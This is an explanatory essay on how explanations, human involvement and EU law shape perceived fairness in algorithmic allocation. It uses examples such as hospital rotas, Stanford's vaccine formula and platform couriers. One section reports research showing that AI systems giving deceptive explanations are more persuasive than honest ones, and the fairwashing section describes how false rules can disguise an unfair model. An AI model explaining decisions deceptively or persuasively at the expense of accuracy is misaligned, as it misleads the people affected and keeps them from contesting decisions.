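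Impartiality doesn't guarantee respect, but the two are connected. If a manager despises a nurse, having a program set the rota instead removes a source of disrespect. A manager can also consider people's circumstances without favouritism, as when he would rearrange the rota for anyone with a dying parent. But the same discretion lets him do favours for friends, and the other nurses can't easily tell which he is doing.

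### A courteous interface

Ochmann, Michels and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived algorithmic fairness*, tested whether humanlike design makes an algorithm seem more respectful. They invited 801 people in the UK who do paid online surveys to apply for a pool of participants for well-paid market research. The applicants believed that the company was real. Ochmann and colleagues accepted or rejected them at random, and told them that the decision came from one of the following:

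- a human resources employee
- an algorithm
- an algorithm with a short rule explanation, which described the information it considered and how it used data on earlier successful applicants
- an algorithm called "Emily", with a photo of a woman and a chat window with greetings, emojis and typing errors.

The table shows how much Emily and the rule explanation changed rejected applicants' ratings, compared with the plain algorithm. The last column shows how much higher ratings were after acceptance than after rejection when a human decided. All scales run from 1 to 7.

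| | Emily | Rule explanation | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal justice | +0.84 | +0.24 | +1.10 |
| Informational justice | +0.36 | +0.48 | +0.90 |
| Procedural justice | −0.25 | +0.21 | +1.27 |
| Distributive justice | −0.07 | +0.04 | +3.27 |

Emily made rejected applicants feel considerably more respected, with less than half as large an effect on accepted applicants. It did not make the rejection seem fairer. Applicants rated the procedure slightly lower with Emily, though this difference could be due to chance. The rule explanation significantly improved only informational justice.

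Unlike the polite messages in the ultimatum game, Emily's friendliness did not backfire, perhaps because the company had no obvious motive to manipulate applicants. Applicants also did not seem to mistake Emily for a person. They had to confirm that they knew who or what would assess them, and they gave the humanlike versions an average of only 3.8 out of 7 for human likeness. They may have responded more to the friendly tone than to the face, but Ochmann and colleagues changed both together.

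Feeling respected may not have made applicants much happier with the decision. Each one-point increase in interpersonal justice was associated with a 0.17-point increase in satisfaction with the algorithm, compared with 0.52 points for distributive justice. If the link between interpersonal justice and satisfaction is causal, Emily's 0.84 points of interpersonal justice would raise satisfaction by about 0.14 points on a seven-point scale, and a procedure that seemed less fair would offset some of that.

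Reasons can convey respect as well. In *Rejected by an AI?*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025) ran a scenario experiment on rejection letters with 921 participants. Letters that explained why the successful candidate was better qualified made people feel better treated, whether an AI or a human had decided. They also improved ratings of the outcome and the process. These letters explained the outcome by comparing two candidates for one job, whereas Ochmann and colleagues' algorithm gave only a general rule. The difference fits the idea that people feel respected when someone has considered their case, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

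The messages from Emily that Ochmann and colleagues reproduce are general. She welcomes applicants, thanks them and asks them to wait. A language model could write something more personal, such as "I'm sorry this clashes with your sister's wedding." To the nurse, this would seem attentive as well as polite. But if the rota program never received her reason, the message would mislead her about how the hospital had decided. The hospital could avoid this by passing her reason to the program, or to a manager, before the rota was final.

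### Someone who answers for the decision

Telling people that a human made a decision does little by itself to make them feel respectfully treated. Rejected applicants in Ochmann and colleagues' experiment rated interpersonal justice almost the same for the human resources employee as for the plain algorithm, with a difference of 0.02 points. Bankins and colleagues also found no significant difference in respectful treatment after a negative decision. However, participants in both experiments were judging a human they never met or spoke to, whereas many people deal with their manager in person.

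Most evidence that a human role helps comes from ratings of fairness. In four studies with people acting as job applicants, Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues found that recruitment driven by an algorithm seemed less fair than recruitment by humans, whether or not an algorithm assisted them. This is consistent with the court experiments by Chen and colleagues. Newman and colleagues argue that it matters whose judgement comes first, and that a manager who can only slightly adjust an algorithm's decision will seem no fairer than the algorithm alone.

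A hospital might instead leave the decision to the program and ask the manager to tell the nurse. The manager could then show the kind of sensitivity that helped in Greenberg's 1993 experiment. But a manager who can't change the rota can do little for a nurse who gives him a good reason to change it. One of Bankins and colleagues' participants objected that there was "no chance to even have the schedule be reconsidered". Another, whom a manager had turned down, complained of not getting "the courtesy to argue my case". For that participant, courtesy included a chance to object before the decision was final, which a manager without authority over the decision could not have offered.

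## Explanations that win acceptance without earning it

A chance to speak can make people feel better about a decision even when it comes too late to change anything. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, describes a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley in which an experimenter set students' workload in one of three ways:

- No voice: the students had no chance to give their opinion.
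- Voice before the decision: the experimenter proposed a heavy workload, asked for the students' views and then moved closer to what they wanted.
- Voice after the decision: the experimenter announced a heavy workload, told the students it was final, invited their comments anyway and then calmly repeated the decision.

Students who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings. Those who spoke afterwards had no control over the decision, but they still thought it was fairer, and felt they had more control, than students who had no chance to speak.

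MacCoun, who has himself studied procedural justice, calls it a double-edged sword. People's wish for a hearing and respectful treatment helps a diverse society live with scarcity and conflict, but it also gives authorities an easy way to make people content with a bad share. Critics call the result false consciousness, a Marxist term for people's mistaken view of a system that works against them.

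In one of MacCoun's examples, the lawyers in a lawsuit had agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared she would refuse it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair. She then agreed to settle. MacCoun also recalls an insurance executive who wanted to make meetings with clients more formal so that fewer of them would contest their claims.

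Perceived fairness can affect what people do when real money is involved. In US federal courts that sent civil cases to non-binding arbitration, people could accept the award or insist on a trial. Their choice was more strongly linked to how fair they thought the procedure was (standardised coefficient .47) than to the size of the award (.20).

None of this proves that the plaintiff was fooled. The settlement may have been good, and she may have cared more about being heard than about the money. We can't call her acceptance mistaken without knowing whether the settlement was actually fair. MacCoun suggests studying this by comparing what people believe about a procedure and its results with what actually happens. This comparison is easier for a hospital rota than for most decisions because the hospital has a record of every request and shift.

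There is also evidence that people are harder to pacify than the objection implies. In a 2001 study by Skitka and Houston, people who had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought a conviction was unfair however fair the trial had been. In the food study by Lee and colleagues, some participants lowered their ratings when the table showed how little someone else had got. But people in both studies had facts about the result that they could weigh against the procedure. A nurse who has only the hospital's account of her rota is less able to judge whether it is fair.

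### Reasons without content

The best-known evidence that people accept empty reasons comes from an experiment on who gets to use a photocopier first. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) approached 120 people about to make copies at a university in New York. The experimenter asked to go first and gave no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or a "placebic" one ("because I have to make copies"), which has the form of a reason but adds no information. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

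| | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% agreed | 93% agreed | 94% agreed |
| Large favour | 24% agreed | 24% agreed | 42% agreed |

Langer and colleagues concluded that when little is at stake, people follow a script and comply if they hear something that sounds like a reason. When the favour was large, the empty reason made no difference. Three unwanted weekend nights are much more like the large favour, so the experiment suggests that a hospital is unlikely to satisfy its nurses with an empty explanation.

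The small-favour groups also had only 15 or 16 people each, so the rise from 60% to 93% comes down to five people. A post on Columbia University's statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), counted 1,514 citations of the paper, many of them uncritical. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, used the same set-up and found that people did respond to the content of the reason, agreeing less often if the asker could have avoided the problem. This is close to the question in fairness theory of whether somebody could have acted differently.

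In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested whether empty explanations increase trust in software. Thirty people used a program that recommended food and gave no explanation, an empty one or a real one. Empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. However, with about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a sizeable difference, and participants were not competing for the food.

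The much larger German experiment by Henning and Langenbach is a better guide to allocation. It found that an empty reason for an automated decision raised fairness ratings only about a quarter as much as the actual cause did. MacCoun, however, cites research in which members of disadvantaged groups readily accepted placebic explanations for their position. If that holds at work, the staff with the most to complain about could be the easiest to placate with an empty reason.

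### Fair-looking accounts of unfair models

An explanation can also be detailed, plausible and wrong. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) use the title word to mean promoting the false belief that a model respects some ethical value. They show how a company could do this with a simple set of rules that imitates a complicated model but looks fairer.

Suppose 50 full-time and 50 part-time nurses request the same weekend off. The hospital's program approves requests from 35 of the full-timers (70%) and 20 of the part-timers (40%). The hospital then announces that nurses with more than five years' service got the weekend. Thirty full-timers and 25 part-timers have served that long, so this rule would give approval rates of 60% and 50%. The rule could match the program's decision for 90 of the 100 nurses, even though it produces a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 30.

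Ten nurses could notice that something is wrong. Five part-timers were refused despite having the required service, and five full-timers got the weekend without having that service. The other 90 would find that the rule fits their own case.

Aïvodji and colleagues automated the search for such rules. Their program, LaundryML, looks for a list of rules with a low value of

(1 − β) × errors + β × unfairness + λ × K

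Here *errors* is the share of cases where the rules disagree with the model, *unfairness* is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, and K is the number of rules. A higher β puts more weight on looking fair, and a higher λ favours shorter lists.

The researchers tested LaundryML on a model that used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The gap between men and women in the model's predictions was 13 percentage points. LaundryML found rules that agreed with the model in 90.8% of cases but had a gap of only 5.8 points. In a second test, on predictions of reoffending, the best rules agreed with the model only 74.8% of the time, so the mismatch would be much easier to spot.

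Explaining decisions one at a time makes the deception easier, because each explanation has to fit only one person's result and the company can give the next person a different one. For 2,634 women in the census test, the prediction was unfavourable and the data showed a gap between men and women with records similar to theirs. For every one of these women, LaundryML found rules that gave the same result but showed no such gap. If a hospital wrote a separate explanation for each of the ten nurses in the example, they might find no contradiction unless they compared explanations.

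The later paper *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such explanations hold up on new cases and found that they mostly do. Rules built to satisfy one group of people fitted others about as well, and rules built for one model also fitted different models. An inspector therefore can't rely on a poor fit to detect a misleading explanation.

These experiments show that fairwashing is possible, but not that any organisation has done it. Nobody read the explanations, so we don't know how many people they would have convinced. The risk is greatest with models whose real workings are hard to describe, and much smaller when a rota program follows a written rule that an inspector can check.

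### Blaming the algorithm at Stanford

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine had 5,000 doses for its first round of COVID-19 vaccinations and had to choose which staff would get them. It ranked people with a formula. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) includes a slide of the method, which gave each employee a score from 0 to 3.48. According to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*, the score depended on:

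- age, with points for people aged 65 and over or 25 and under
- job and department, based on how common COVID-19 was there, the share of positive tests and the share of all tests collected
- the state of California's public health guidelines.

New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) reported that only seven of more than 1,300 residents, who are doctors in training, made the list. Many of the residents were treating COVID-19 patients. A resident told the Los Angeles Times that the list included some senior doctors who had worked from home since the start of the pandemic.

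The formula went wrong in several ways. Most residents fell between the two age groups it favoured. In The Stanford Daily's first report, *Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation*, a chief resident explained that residents also got no priority for location, because they moved between units and had no assigned one. The formula also seems to have counted the exposure that people's jobs implied on paper. *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020) gives the example of a 68-year-old senior doctor who now saw patients remotely but could still rank ahead of a resident on a COVID-19 ward.

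Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard who works on AI, said that a trial run would have exposed the problem quickly. Stanford could have asked staff for their job, age and level of training, and checked who ranked highest.

The Hill's *Stanford doctors hold protest over university’s vaccine rollout plan* (2020), BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) and The Stanford Daily reported the several explanations that followed. Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) quotes the residents' version.

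| Who gave the explanation | What went wrong | Who or what was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| An official email | The algorithm "failed to include trainees despite the best efforts of many leaders" | The algorithm |
| A director, speaking to protesters | "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work" | The algorithm |
| The head of the paediatrics department | Leaders did not realise that age would keep nearly all residents out of the first 5,000 doses | The leaders |
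| The chief medical officer | Lists meant for review went out as if they were final | Whoever released the lists |
| The council of chief residents | Leaders knew of the error on Tuesday and chose not to correct it before Friday | The leaders |

The chief medical officer declined to tell The Stanford Daily whether leaders had known of an error in the algorithm before the lists came out.

The email and the director's remark both offer an excuse. Excuses tend to work better than justifications, but this one was weak because the formula involved no machine learning. People at Stanford had chosen the factors and weights, and the computer applied them. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in medical algorithms, said that people who designed an algorithm should not "hide behind 'an error in the algorithm'".

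The residents were also unusually well placed to reject the excuse. They knew who worked on the wards and could find out who had been offered a dose. More than 200 residents and fellows protested on Friday 18 December, according to The Stanford Daily. By Monday night, Stanford had vaccinated more than 600 residents and fellows, and individual departments, rather than the formula, were deciding who went first. If the residents had accepted the excuse, many would probably have waited longer for a vaccine while treating patients. People who know less about each other's shares may be easier to convince. In the food study, some people blamed themselves for results that depended on a rule they had not chosen.

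Stanford had a better argument available. Its chief medical officer pointed out that a formula based on the risk of severe illness puts young staff further back, while one based on contact with patients puts other people further back. Staff could have discussed this choice before the vaccine arrived. At the University of California, San Francisco, managers, doctors and ethicists put everyone who worked in COVID-19 units and emergency rooms, including cleaners, in one priority group. One surgeon there got her appointment by lottery. A nurse could quickly understand this arrangement and her place in it.

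### A better test of an explanation

Most of the experiments in this field ask whether an explanation makes people rate a decision as fairer. By that measure, Stanford's excuse would have been a good explanation if the residents had believed it. Schoeffer and Kuehl (2021), in *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions?*, propose a different test: an explanation should increase perceived fairness if, and only if, the system is fair. Writing F for the average fairness rating, it has to meet two conditions:

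F(fair, explained) > F(fair, unexplained)

F(unfair, explained) < F(unfair, unexplained)

Suppose nurses rate two rotas at 3 out of 5 when nobody explains them. One follows the hospital's rule, and in the other the manager has quietly moved friends to better shifts. The hospital tries three kinds of explanation, with these invented results:

| | Fair rota | Unfair rota |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 4.2 | 4.1 |
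| Explanation B | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Explanation C | 3.6 | 2.2 |

A researcher who tested only the fair rota would recommend A, although A persuades nurses that any rota is fair. Nurses who read B prefer the fair rota, but B also makes the manager's favouritism look fairer than giving no explanation would. Only C meets both conditions, but it has the lowest rating for the fair rota, and a hospital that chose explanations by their average ratings would never pick it.

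Schoeffer and Kuehl designed an experiment on this principle, but their paper has no results. They planned to use 480 real home loan applications to train two programs, one that approves men and women at the same rate and one that decides mostly by gender. Participants would read explanations from one program or the other, in one of the four styles Binns and colleagues had tested, and a control group would get no explanation.

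Schoeffer and Kuehl name Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019), in *Explaining Models*, as the closest earlier experiment. Dodge and colleagues varied the fairness of a program that predicted whether offenders would commit another crime, and showed its explanations to more than 160 people. Some styles of explanation were better at revealing unfairness in the model as a whole, and others at revealing that a particular person had been treated inconsistently. Some styles also seemed less fair than others, whatever the problem. Schoeffer and Kuehl object that the experiment measured fairness with a single question and that most people know little about predicting crime.

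In Wang and colleagues' experiment on qualifications for online work, a claim of openness did not hide the algorithm's bias, but the workers had been told the error rates outright. It is harder for an explanation to make bias apparent when people have to discover it themselves.

In a later study, *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl had people guess occupations from short biographies with the help of an AI's recommendations. The explanations highlighted the words that had most influenced each recommendation. When those words were related to gender, people thought the AI was less fair and overruled it more often. But the explanations did not help them tell its correct recommendations from its mistakes. They reacted to whether the highlighted words looked suspicious, so someone could make an unfair model look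 fair by highlighting other words.

The test is also hard to apply to allocation because somebody has to decide which rota is fair. Schoeffer and Kuehl would check that participants share the same standard. This works for the manager's favouritism, which most nurses would condemn, but not when nurses disagree about whether to share weekends equally or by preference. In that case, an explanation that raises one nurse's rating and lowers another's may have informed them both. A survey can't settle which rota is fair either. *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (2021), a study of how people think services should be allocated, warns that perceived fairness is no "panacea" even if researchers ask the people affected, because people can come to see an unjust arrangement as legitimate.

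### Persuasive language models

Language models make it easy to produce explanations like A. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems and can amplify belief in misinformation* (2024), Danry and colleagues asked 1,192 people to judge news headlines with the help of an AI. People were more likely to believe a wrong label when the AI added a deceptive explanation than when it gave the label alone. The deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. People's trust in AI and habit of careful thinking made little difference to whether they were misled, but logically invalid explanations were less credible.

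Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations gave people more confidence in a model's answers but did not make the answers more accurate (*What large language models know and what people think they know*, 2025). In a study of almost 77,000 people in the UK, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, 2025).

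None of these experiments involved dividing a resource, and a nurse knows more about her own ward than most people know about a news headline. Still, a hospital that adjusted its chatbot until complaints fell could end up rewarding this kind of persuasion. A safer check would be to plant errors in sample rotas, such as wrong contract hours or a swapped shift, and see whether nurses who talk to the chatbot find more of them than nurses who don't.

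### What people are owed

So far, the case for good explanations has rested on their effects on people's opinions. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that institutions owe people explanations for another reason:

1. Employers, schools and public offices have power over people who often can't easily leave.
2. These people have a strong interest in what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. They need to be able to put their interests and values to those who decide, and to pursue them within the institution.
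3. To do this, they have to know the rules, why the institution thinks the rules are justified, and how the rules led to a particular decision.
4. Institutions can provide this at a tolerable cost, so they have a duty to do so.

On this view, an explanation that leads a nurse to file a complaint has succeeded, because it helped her stand up for herself. Empty and fairwashed explanations fail even if she is content with them, because she would be planning around a rule that doesn't exist and couldn't challenge the real one. The duty would hold whether or not the law recognised it.

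A critic could reply that explanations are a poor way to protect people. Few nurses have the time or training to examine a scheduling program, and an independent auditor with all the data would catch far more problems. Insisting on explanations could also lead to more deaths if it ruled out a program that nobody could explain but that saved more lives when allocating donor organs.

The point about auditors is only partly convincing. An auditor can find out whether part-time nurses do worse than full-time ones, but won't know that one nurse's contract hours are out of date, or that she would have asked for a different weekend if she had known the rule. The organ example is harder to answer. Vredenburgh weighs people's interests against what would be lost by protecting them, so a large enough loss could defeat the argument, and several lives might well be enough. A hospital that publishes its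 rota rule loses very little by comparison.

Stanford would have lost little by publishing its formula a week early. The residents knew they had no fixed unit, and they could have told the people who wrote the formula in time to change it.

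## Legal rights to an explanation and to a review

Stanford's residents had to protest to get the vaccine sooner. In the European Union, people who object to an automated decision may also be able to rely on the law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to organisations that handle personal data. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to how risky their use is, and the Platform Work Directive protects people who get their work through apps. All three laws cover some allocation decisions, although lawmakers did not write them with hospital rotas in mind.

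### A phone contract in Vienna

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. Exceptions include decisions that a contract requires and decisions to which the person has explicitly agreed. In those two cases, the organisation must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

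Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided that it does in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When CK asked how the agency had reached this result, it said it had given certain data about her equal weight. It also gave her a score that made her look very creditworthy, which contradicted the decision.

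An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had told CK too little. The city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling then decided that the agency had done enough, although it had disclosed nothing more. CK went back to court, and an expert listed what she would need:

- the data the agency had used about her
- the formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

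The expert added that, to check all this, she would need a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice set a different standard. People are entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step of the calculation meets this standard. An organisation also can't refuse to explain because its system is too complex. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

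The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation has to be true, and questionnaires on informational justice can't show whether it is. A company that presented LaundryML's imitation rules as its procedure would not meet this requirement, however closely the rules matched its decisions.

The ruling covers both how the system works and how it reached the person's own result, so it requires elements of a rule explanation and an outcome explanation. The Court ruled this way mainly because people can't effectively contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

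The ruling's implications for allocations are less clear. The Court suggested a "what if" explanation for a credit profile, which it treated as depending on the person's own data. The result of an allocation also depends on other people's claims, so a court might want a fuller explanation from an organisation that divides a limited resource.

The nurse might not be able to use these rights. Three weekend nights may not affect her significantly enough, and if a manager seriously considers each rota and can change it, the decision is not solely automated. If the manager approves whatever the program proposes, the decision may still count as solely automated. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can count as an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. A real review by the manager could therefore make the rota seem fairer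 to the nurse while weakening her legal claim to an explanation. She would keep the right to see and correct her own data, which is enough to deal with wrong contract hours.

### The AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act closes part of this gap because it also applies when a person makes the decision based on an AI system's output. Henning and Langenbach quote a draft of the article, then numbered 68c, which gives people a right to a meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that uses the system must provide this explanation, but Henning and Langenbach point out that the Act doesn't specify how. The article doesn't give a right to have the decision reviewed or changed.

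The right applies only when the Act classes the system as high-risk and the decision has serious effects. High-risk uses include allocating tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits. A program that gives the best shifts to nurses with high commitment scores would probably count as high-risk, while one that only matches requests to vacancies might not. A fixed formula like Stanford's, whose factors and weights people chose, might not count as AI under the Act.

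The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so postponing those duties could in practice delay the right to an explanation too. Anyone relying on this right would need to check the current version of the Act.

### A courier with a suspended account

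The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is much more specific. It treats decisions about who gets which assignments, and at what price, as significantly affecting workers. Its rules on algorithms also cover self-employed people. An app that offers nurses single shifts at different hospitals could count as a platform, but an ordinary hospital that schedules its own staff does not.

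Suppose Sofia delivers meals in Milan through an app, and that Italian law gives her the Directive's minimum rights. The software decides which orders to offer her. One day the platform suspends her account because several customers reported missing food. Her rights apply in this order:

1. By her first working day, the platform must tell her in writing which kinds of decisions its software makes or supports, the main factors it considers, how much each matters and how her own behaviour affects the results. It must also tell her the grounds on which it suspends accounts. She can ask for more detail at any time.
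2. A human must make the decision to suspend her. The software may recommend it.
3. She must receive written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect.
4. She can discuss the facts and reasons with a contact person, who must have the training and authority for the job.
5. She can ask for a review. The platform has two weeks from her request to send a precise written reply that gives its grounds.
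6. If the suspension violated her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that isn't possible, compensate her.

In the last two steps, the deadline for correcting a wrongful decision can fall before the deadline for replying to a request for review. If the platform suspends Sofia on 1 March and she asks for a review on 6 March, its reply is due by 20 March. But it has to correct a wrongful suspension by 15 March, two weeks after it made the decision. The article is called "Human review", but its paragraph on reviews does not specify that a human has to carry them out.

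The platform must also give Sofia and its other workers a private way to contact one another, so they can compare the explanations they receive. A court can order the platform to hand over evidence, and the platform may not punish her for complaining.

The article on explanations and reviews doesn't apply to "business users". A 2019 EU regulation, which has its own rules on reasons and complaints, defines these roughly as people or companies that offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary as part of their trade. A platform might argue that its self-employed couriers are business users, so Sofia's employment status could affect her right to a review after all.

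### An order that went to someone else

Most of the software's decisions about Sofia are less serious than a suspension. On a slow evening, it offers a well-paid order to another courier, and she earns nothing for half an hour. She has the right to an oral or written explanation of this decision and can ask for a review. But the platform doesn't have to send her written reasons unprompted, and no human has to be involved in the original decision.

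In practice, Sofia may never learn that there was a decision to ask about. A courier notices a suspension at once but doesn't see the orders that went to others. Sofia might notice only that her income has fallen by a fifth since the spring, and she could find it hard to say which of several thousand decisions she wants explained.

Platforms must also give written reasons for decisions with effects similar to a suspension, and for those that affect "essential aspects" of the working relationship. Sofia could argue that months of poor offers have such effects, but a single lost order almost certainly doesn't. Courts will have to decide the cases in between.

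The Directive also doesn't specify that an explanation must include other people's claims. If Sofia is told "You were too far away", adding that the other courier was 600 metres closer to the restaurant would let her judge whether the reason is a good one, without identifying anyone.

| | Rule explanation | Outcome explanation | Outcome control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, for solely automated decisions with significant effects | The procedure and principles applied | Which of the person's data led to the result, and how | A human can intervene, and the person can contest the decision |
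| AI Act, Article 86 | The role of the AI system | The main elements of the decision | None |
| Platform Work Directive, for a lost order | Main factors and their importance, by the first working day | Oral or written, if the worker asks | A review, with a written reply within two weeks |
| Platform Work Directive, for a suspended account | Grounds for suspension, by the first working day | Written reasons by the day it takes effect | The same review |

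The general information could still be valuable for ordinary allocations. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled against the system Deliveroo used to give riders access to shifts. According to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), riders who had missed work got less access, even if they had been ill or on strike. A platform with such a system would now have to tell workers how missed shifts affect their access. A rider might not object to any single allocation but could object to that rule, and a union could do so before anyone lost a shift. Platforms have to consult workers' representatives before making major changes to such systems, and those with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for an expert to help, as long as the cost is proportionate.

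### How many countries have complied

A directive generally gives workers rights against a private company only once their country has written it into national law. The deadline for doing so was 2 December 2026, and *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that the other 23 member states missed it. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian report on the same subject, lists Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania among its keywords.

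According to Simet and Bacciarelli, about half of the countries without a law were debating one at the start of December, while eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) note in *Employees without Employers* that Germany's upper house had urged the government to present a draft before the deadline. Governments that miss the deadline can be fined. In 2025, the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting an earlier directive on protecting whistleblowers.

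A courier in Berlin therefore has far weaker rights to an explanation than Sofia, though the GDPR protects them both. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million under existing law for dismissing drivers through automated systems. Outside the EU, the International Labour Organization has a new treaty on platform work, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

### Do these rights make decisions seem fairer?

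Taken together, these laws combine explanations, human involvement and a chance to contest the decision. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested all three in one experiment. They asked 267 people to read about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had refused her a loan. The versions differed in four ways:

- Explanation: participants read only which information the bank had requested, or also how much each item counted and which changes would have led to approval.
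- Human oversight: the decision was fully automated, or a bank employee checked cases in which the system was uncertain.
- Appeal: Kim had no appeal, could object and send new information to the same system, or could ask a new person to decide afresh.
- Stakes: the loan was for a house or for a holiday.

Explanations raised ratings of informational fairness, and the chance to appeal raised ratings of procedural fairness. Both effects were substantial. After adjustment for the other factors, explanations accounted for about 22% of the variation in informational fairness, and appeals for about 14% of the variation in procedural fairness. The kind of appeal Kim had made no significant difference to procedural fairness overall. The stakes made no clear difference to either rating.

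Human oversight had no detectable effect. The data were about seven times as likely if oversight made no difference to procedural fairness as if it did. In an unplanned analysis, Yurrita and colleagues found that people thought the process was slightly less consistent and more biased when an employee was involved.

This seems to conflict with the court experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which people saw no gap between a human decision and one made with an algorithm's help. However, a human made the final decision in every court case, while the bank employee saw only the uncertain applications, so participants had no reason to think that anyone had looked at Kim's. The Directive requires a human to decide on suspensions, which is closer to the court experiments, at least if the person does more than click "approve".

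Participants rated the appeals themselves less positively. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated whether Kim had been able to express her views and influence the outcome.

| | No appeal | Same system reconsiders | New person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim could express her views | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim could influence the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

All six averages are below zero. An appeal made people more confident that the bank could correct a mistake, but they still thought that Kim had little say. In the food study, fairness ratings rose most when people could discuss the division and change it themselves. Forty-seven of Yurrita and colleagues' participants asked for a way to negotiate or talk to a person. Sofia's contact person could provide this if the platform gives them enough time and authority.

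The experiment also bears on the Court's argument that people need an explanation to contest a decision. If participants had reasoned the same way, they should have valued the appeal more when Kim also received an explanation, but they didn't. The data were about 13 times as likely if the explanation and the appeal had no such combined effect on procedural fairness as if they had one. However, nobody in the experiment had to write an appeal. Someone who did would find it hard to dispute reasons she didn't know, and the study can't show whether explanations lead to better appeals.

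The study has other limits as evidence for these laws. Participants judged a stranger's loan, which is not an allocation among competing claimants, and they rated fairness rather than acceptance. They also never learned whether an appeal succeeded. Yurrita and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Vaccaro and others in which none of the appeal designs improved perceived fairness. Pignataro's Italian voucher trial is designed to come closer to a real test, because appealing has a cost there.

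The large German experiment by Henning and Langenbach is more useful on what an explanation should contain. It found that reasons about the applicant's own case helped most, which supports the Directive's right to an explanation of a particular decision more than its requirement to provide general information on the first working day.

Across all three cases, ratings did not differ significantly between explanations that named the cause and those that gave a "what if". The Court's suggestion is therefore defensible by this measure, although naming the cause did better in the daycare case. The rule for university admission was much longer than the others and raised ratings by only 0.17 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.51 for an empty reference to the regulations. Henning and Langenbach think its length may be the reason. That would support the Court's insistence on concise explanations,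 but the experiment did not vary length separately.

Henning and Langenbach note that section 39(2) of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act exempts some automated decisions from the duty to give reasons, even though individual reasons helped most for these decisions. Such effects are still modest compared with the differences between people. The reasons, the decision maker and people's backgrounds together accounted for only 7% to 12% of the variation in ratings.

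### Trade secrets

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Dun & Bradstreet made this argument, and Austrian law supported it by generally denying people access to information that would expose such secrets.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected such a blanket rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This arrangement suits allocations because fully checking one usually requires looking at other people's claims. An authority could look at all the couriers' locations and confirm that the nearest one got the order, without showing Sofia where the others were.

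The objection is also weaker than it sounds, because the Court doesn't consider a formula a good explanation. Sofia can learn that distance counts for more than customer ratings without learning enough to build a rival app.

But an independent check takes time. CK won her case in Austria in October 2019, the Court of Justice did not give its interpretation until February 2025, and the dispute then had to go back to the court in Vienna. Few people would spend more than five years finding out why they couldn't have a €10 phone contract, and an explanation of one Saturday's work rota would come too late to be useful.

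### Gaming

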